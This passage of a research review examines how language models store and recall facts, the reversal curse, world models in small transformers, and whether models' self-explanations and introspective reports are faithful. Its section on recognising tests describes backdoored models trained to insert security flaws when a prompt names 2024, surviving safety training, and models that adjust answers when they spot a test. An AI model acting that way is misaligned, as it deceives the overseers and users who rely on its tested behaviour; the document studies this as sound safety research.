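Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded far more facts, but the share of facts they encoded but could not recall also grew.

Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test, with or without the context, it would encode 99 per cent of the facts but know only 66 per cent. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this effect smaller, but pass rates for single tests would better measure how much the context helps. Calderon and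 colleagues defend the asymmetry, arguing that one successful reproduction is enough to show storage, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 per cent in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. For the largest models, failure to recall them now seems to be the bigger problem, at least for facts prominent enough to be on Wikipedia.

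### Could the context give the answer away?

The encoding tests show the model a median of 100 words about the subject, which could help it guess the answer. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues made sure the answer never appears in the passage before the gap. They also had a language model select the gaps and told it to reject easy ones. For example, it was to reject "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg, because a model can fill that gap without knowing anything about the airline. Further checks removed all but 12,031 of the 33,709 candidate gaps. The researchers also turned thinking off so that models could not work out the answer in writing.

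These precautions reduce guessing but don't rule it out. A model can combine two facts without writing out the steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The language model that judged which gaps were too easy may also have misjudged what a stronger model can infer. Gemma 3 1B's encoding score of 14.3 per cent suggests that a weak model cannot guess most of the answers, but GPT-5 holds far more facts about bands, films and towns and can make better guesses.

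In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20 per cent of those not encoded. The encoding tests must therefore be detecting a real difference between facts. The difference might be in storage, but it might also be in how easy the answers are to infer, because an answer that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to work out by thinking. For the best models, the comparison also rests on few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40.

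A more direct check would test a model on passages about events that happened after its training ended. The model could not have stored those facts, so its score would show how often it can answer from the context alone. Without that check, success in the original context is good evidence that a model has stored something about a fact, but the 95 to 98 per cent figure is better read as an upper estimate.

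### The reversal curse

An association in a language model often works in only one direction, unlike a database record. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 different ways, always with the name and description in the same order.

After training on facts that gave the description before the name, GPT-3 supplied the name 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but supplied the description 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first, it answered correctly 50.0 per cent of the time in the trained direction and never in the other. Its output probabilities did not reveal these name-first facts in reverse either, since the correct name was no more likely than a random name from the training set when the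 model was given the description.

A simple associative memory behaves the same way. The entry vkᵀ returns the value v when given the key k, but when given v it returns v(k · v), which is a multiple of v, possibly zero, and never k. Retrieving k from v would require a second entry, kvᵀ. Ordinary training does not encourage a model to store one, because it rewards only predicting later words from earlier ones. When both halves of a fact are in the prompt, attention can connect them directly, and Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could then reverse the fact easily.

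The effect also seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the 1,573 parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each. GPT-4's failures might reflect training to withhold information about private people, but Llama 1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

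A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact supports it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence may not produce a valid inverse. "Michael Jordan plays basketball", for example, does not make Jordan the only correct answer to "Who plays basketball?" To avoid this problem, Calderon and colleagues added details to their reverse questions where necessary. They asked, for instance, which film by a particular director premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, rather than just which film premiered there.

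In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are too rare to have many chances to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models trained with such remedies seem to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact that works in both directions.

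### Recognising a reversed fact

Current models have a milder form of the problem. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74 per cent when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

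Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide evidence for a different explanation. They finetuned six models on invented facts like those of Berglund and colleagues, then tested them with open questions and with four answer options. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, as percentages:

| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
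| Name, then description | What is this person known for? | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name, then description | Who fits this description? | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | What is this person known for? | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description, then name | Who fits this description? | 86.1 | 31.4 |

In the second row, the model can hardly ever produce the name but usually recognises it, which is the same pattern Calderon and colleagues found. The last row is surprising because the model can produce the name from the description, yet when choosing the name from four options it does little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

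Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name from the question or the options. If the name came first in training, a model can recall the description that goes with each listed name and pick the name whose description matches, without needing a link from description to name. If the description came first, the model cannot recall it by starting from the name. In one case, a model attributed "Abyssal Melodies" to Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

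A model that recognises a reversed fact has therefore not necessarily stored a reverse link, because the answer options supply the starting point for the forward link, much as the original context does in the encoding tests. This could also explain the multiple-choice results on WikiProfile, though its facts are real and the training text may well contain many of them in both orders.

### Why thinking helps

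Written reasoning helps here even though most of the questions require only one fact, not a chain of facts. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking might simply produce more varied answers, making it more likely that one of them is right. In the models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent across the eight samples, which greater variety would not do. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, consistency fell.

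Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions, where recall was weaker, and by 12 points on direct ones. This reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. With thinking on, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer, even when allowed 100 attempts. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a hard set of factual questions, the model's accuracy was 26.2 per cent with this filler and 20.6 per cent without thinking. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to help by itself. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results on this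 set worse.

The content of the reasoning also helped. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but answered correctly when it could think and list the kings in order. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. A related fact may work like part of the original context by providing a key that the question lacks.

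This also means that a false step in the reasoning can lead to a false answer. On the same hard questions, the model answered correctly 41.4 per cent of the time when every fact it wrote in its reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared different attempts at the same question.

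Asking for more reasoning helps little in models that already reason. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four such models and gained an average of 0.8 points. Training was more effective. When they rewarded GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for correct answers to trivia questions, its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. Its score on questions that people had typed into Google rose from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent, although it had not been trained on them. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner, without visibly better reasoning.

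### Prompts instead of activations

Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be the same as recall that depends on context. If so, a fact that seems to be available only from a model's activations would also appear in its output with the right prompt. This could explain why many answers were missing from 1,000 samples, since Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording. To test this, researchers could give the same open models the original passages and let them reason before answering, then check whether the answers now include the facts that only the classifier had found.

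Prompts can do much of what a classifier does here, and they work on models whose activations are private. Their main limitation is that the most effective prompt, the original passage, is available only to someone who already knows where the fact came from. A company that wants to know whether a model has memorised a customer's address can test it with the page that contained the address. Someone without that page can still ask in several formats, let the model think and offer options, but these methods miss some stored facts. Even with thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about one in eight of the facts it encoded. Classifiers need less context, but they require just as much knowledge because someone has to supply the candidate answers and label the training examples.

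When a small model answers a question wrongly, that is reasonable evidence that it never stored the fact. This is usually not true of a large model asked about a subject that Wikipedia covers. Of the WikiProfile facts that GPT-5 got wrong without thinking, almost nine in ten had passed a test of whether the model had encoded them. For Gemma 3 1B, the share was about one in seven.

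## What answers and self-explanations say about the mechanism behind them

A model's correct answers usually fit more than one explanation of how it produced them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Two models that give the same answers to every question in a test may compute them differently, and asking more questions of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that ignored the game so far and gave each column the same probability would still predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions if the columns were 1,000 discs high, because columns are rarely full. A researcher who checked only whether the moves were legal might conclude that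 the model keeps track of the board.

The same problem arises with facts. A small transformer that stores facts in its MLP can give the same answer to every training question as one that stores them in its embeddings. An experimenter has to swap parts to tell the two apart. When Dugan and colleagues replaced a fact-storing MLP, the transformer gave the new facts with over 99 per cent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues inserted new facts by replacing the embeddings and leaving the MLP unchanged.

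Perfect accuracy also does not show how a model arranges what it has learned. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to memorise networks of 60 points by naming a point that follows the one in the prompt. Accuracy was above 99.9 per cent on every type of network. The researchers then checked whether points close together in the network also had similar vectors in the model's last layer. The rank correlation was only 0.04 for points in a ring, but 0.63 for a network with mostly local links and a few long-range ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had found embeddings that reflected distances across their network, but could not fully explain why. Reddy and colleagues conclude that memorising alone does not create such a layout, which appears only when the task and the network rule out enough of the alternatives.

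### What errors can rule out

Answers reveal more about the mechanism behind them when the candidate mechanisms would produce different answers. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues' two types of model made different mistakes when they were too small to store all their facts. A researcher can look for such differences by choosing inputs on which one mechanism should fail.

Vafa and colleagues did this with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". The training data did not include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. Given new pairs of intersections, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the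 shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

A model that navigates by a correct map should also pass a test that Vafa and colleagues call compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, the model should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk model did so only about half the time, and the other two at most 10 per cent of the time. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

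The weakness showed in practice when the researchers forced detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

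Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. Their tests rule out a correct map that the models use reliably on every route. But a model could contain a correct map and still give wrong turns because it tracked its position incorrectly.

### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a largely accurate map inside the random-walk model. They derived a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activations there. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position on new rides at least 90 per cent of the time. A classifier also predicted which intersection a given move would lead to, with 89 per cent accuracy at intersections left out of its training.

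To check that the model uses the map, researchers started with a taxi one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. The model then made the correct move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 tests, compared with 8 per cent when they used directions for random intersections.

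The errors came mainly from superposition, in which the model packs thousands of intersection directions into a few hundred dimensions, so they interfere. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and another intersection can become the most active. The model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Long rides still far from their destination made up 0.1 per cent of situations in training but 5.4 per cent in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

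They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection, so the errors arose later. The test was meant to detect an incoherent map, but it also detected a good map combined with unreliable tracking, and outputs alone had not distinguished the two.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for the other two models. In the shortest-route model, only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard, although the model did encode usable information about the direction of its destination. Some of this difference may come from the method, since Vafa and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified the same model's position in 91 per cent of examples.

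Internal and external tests gave consistent results in one comparison. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the map reconstructed from a transformer was more accurate when the transformer had also learned to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models and could recover streets with 95 per cent accuracy from the one with this extra training, compared with 82 per cent from the one without it.

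### Orbits, board games and puzzles

Giving a model a task it wasn't originally trained for can reveal what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this task. But the formula that best fit its answers was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas resembled Newton's. A comparison system that received the true masses, distances and velocities recovered the right law every time.

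This is good evidence that the finetuned model did not calculate forces using Newton's law. It is weaker evidence about what the original model's activations contained, because finetuning may fail to use information that is there.

The same study took models trained on Othello and finetuned them to reproduce the board. The models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Training a model only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish boards that allow the same ones. Similarly, in the taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. But that model could still distinguish nearly all of them, so a model can group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map.

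Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures more aggressively. They trained 24 models on chess games and played them against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest sets of games had made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time. But the opponent forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against one of these models, trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40 per cent against another, trained on 16 million human games. The second model failed in 86 per cent of games when they began with 60 random legal moves, which took it further from games that people play.

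One such failure is enough to refute the claim that a model follows the rules in every position, whatever its internals look like, but it doesn't show why the model failed. Balogh and Jelasity also used a classifier to read the board from the last layer, and found that the model's moves hardly depended on what the classifier read. For the model trained on 10 million random games, they tried an opponent that made the classifier's reading as wrong as possible. Only 14 per cent of the illegal moves this opponent provoked would have been legal on the board the classifier read, so misreading the board does not explain most of them. However, the model may have used a representation of the board in an earlier layer.

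Large language models can fail in similar ways. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined who sat where. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent judgments about which further clues could be true (its compression score was 0.21). GPT-4's correct solutions therefore did not come from a procedure that consistently tracked the remaining arrangements, though it may have represented them and failed to use them in its judgments.

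### Asking the model how it did it

A model may produce an explanation of its answer by a different computation from the one that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92, while a parallel path computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

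The model's explanation correctly describes how children learn to add at school, and the training text must contain that description many times. The model probably learned to explain addition from such passages. It learned to do addition because training strengthened whatever computation predicted the right digits, and nothing required the explanation to match that computation. Attribution graphs leave out part of the computation, so this one cannot rule out carrying. But the model's explanation did not mention the approximate path.

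Researchers can sometimes show, without looking inside a model, that its explanation of an answer is incomplete. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such explanations often mislead. Turpin and colleagues compared models' answers after multiple-choice examples with and without a pattern in which the first option was always correct. The pattern made the models more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned it.

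Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be part of the mechanism than an explanation written afterward, because the model takes it as input when producing the answer. The answer may still not depend on that reasoning, which can be tested, for example, by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A correct self-report could still be a plausible guess. A model trained on text about language models could describe how one works, and a model that has just written three sentences about bread could infer from them that it is representing bread internally. To count as an accurate report of an internal state, the answer must depend on that state and not only on the training data or the preceding text.

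In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its activations. Lindsey found a direction for a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activations. He told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. In the clearest cases, it reported an insertion before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the insertion from its own words.

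The lack of false alarms makes the 20 per cent meaningful, since a model that always claimed to notice something would appear to detect every insertion. But even under the best conditions, the model missed about four insertions in five. Adding an artificial vector also differs from an ordinary computation, so the result does not mean that a model can report how it adds two numbers.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can mix accurate and invented reports about itself. The researcher put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researcher also inserted the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its judgment about whether it had meant the word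 depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false.

Follow-up studies in 2026 tested open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied an insertion, even when its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. When the model was given accurate information about how introspection might work in a transformer, the share of insertions it reported rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. A model that denies an insertion may therefore have detected it without reporting it.

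Lederman and Mahowald, in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, tried to separate the two explanations. They concluded that models partly infer an insertion from how unusual the prompt seems and partly detect a disturbance in their own activations. With the second process, models could tell that something had changed but often not what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detecting an insertion and naming the concept relied on largely different parts of the model. They attributed the ability to post-training because base models lacked the mechanism.

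These results suggest that some models can sometimes report that their activations have changed, but less reliably report what the change represents. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space is the part of the activations that a model can report. If so, most of the computation lies outside it, which would help explain why a model can add correctly but describe a method it didn't use.

### When a model recognises a test

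Test answers also have limited value if the model behaves differently outside the test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen the same answers a harmless model would give.

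The researchers planted this difference, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model can also learn to recognise typical features of a test and adjust its answers. Varying the setting helps, but no finite set of prompts covers every cue a model might respond to. A model's answer on a recognisable bias benchmark therefore may not show whether it uses the same association elsewhere.

Internal evidence can help here. In later work that Barez and colleagues cite, linear classifiers could tell from the model's activations whether the year had triggered the bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers knew what to look for and had examples of both cases, and someone testing an unfamiliar model would have neither advantage.

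### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can also rely too much on internals. They mainly criticize finding a pattern in a model's activations and calling it a belief, a desire or an intention. As with the truth classifiers, the pattern may only coincide with the concept, for example by tracking what experts widely believe. Activations can therefore also underdetermine the explanation.

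Even if the pattern tracks what the model treats as true, it need not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch how the model's behaviour changes, to tell whether its state is more like belief or acceptance. A classifier trained on a list of true and false sentences cannot distinguish the two.

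They borrow two examples from neuroscience. The first is that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, because the feather's role only makes sense to someone who has seen birds fly. The second is about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body, but observations of fish catching prey showed that prey produce much more local signals. When researchers applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

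The argument is strongest for psychological terms, whose meaning depends on behaviour in many situations. A narrower claim, such as that a direction represents one Manhattan intersection, needs much less behavioural evidence, but it still needs some. Beckmann and colleagues knew that the taxi model used its map because changing the position encoded in its activations changed its next turn. They also started from the failures that Vafa and colleagues had found. Without those failures, they would have had little reason to look for interference between intersections.

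Barez and colleagues agree that the two kinds of evidence depend on each other. They add that an internal explanation may identify one real path to an answer but miss others, and may hold in one setting but fail in another. For example, a researcher might find a basketball direction that makes a model answer "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. The researcher could then test the direction on other players, other wordings and stories that never ask about sport to see whether it carries the association in general or only affects that answer.
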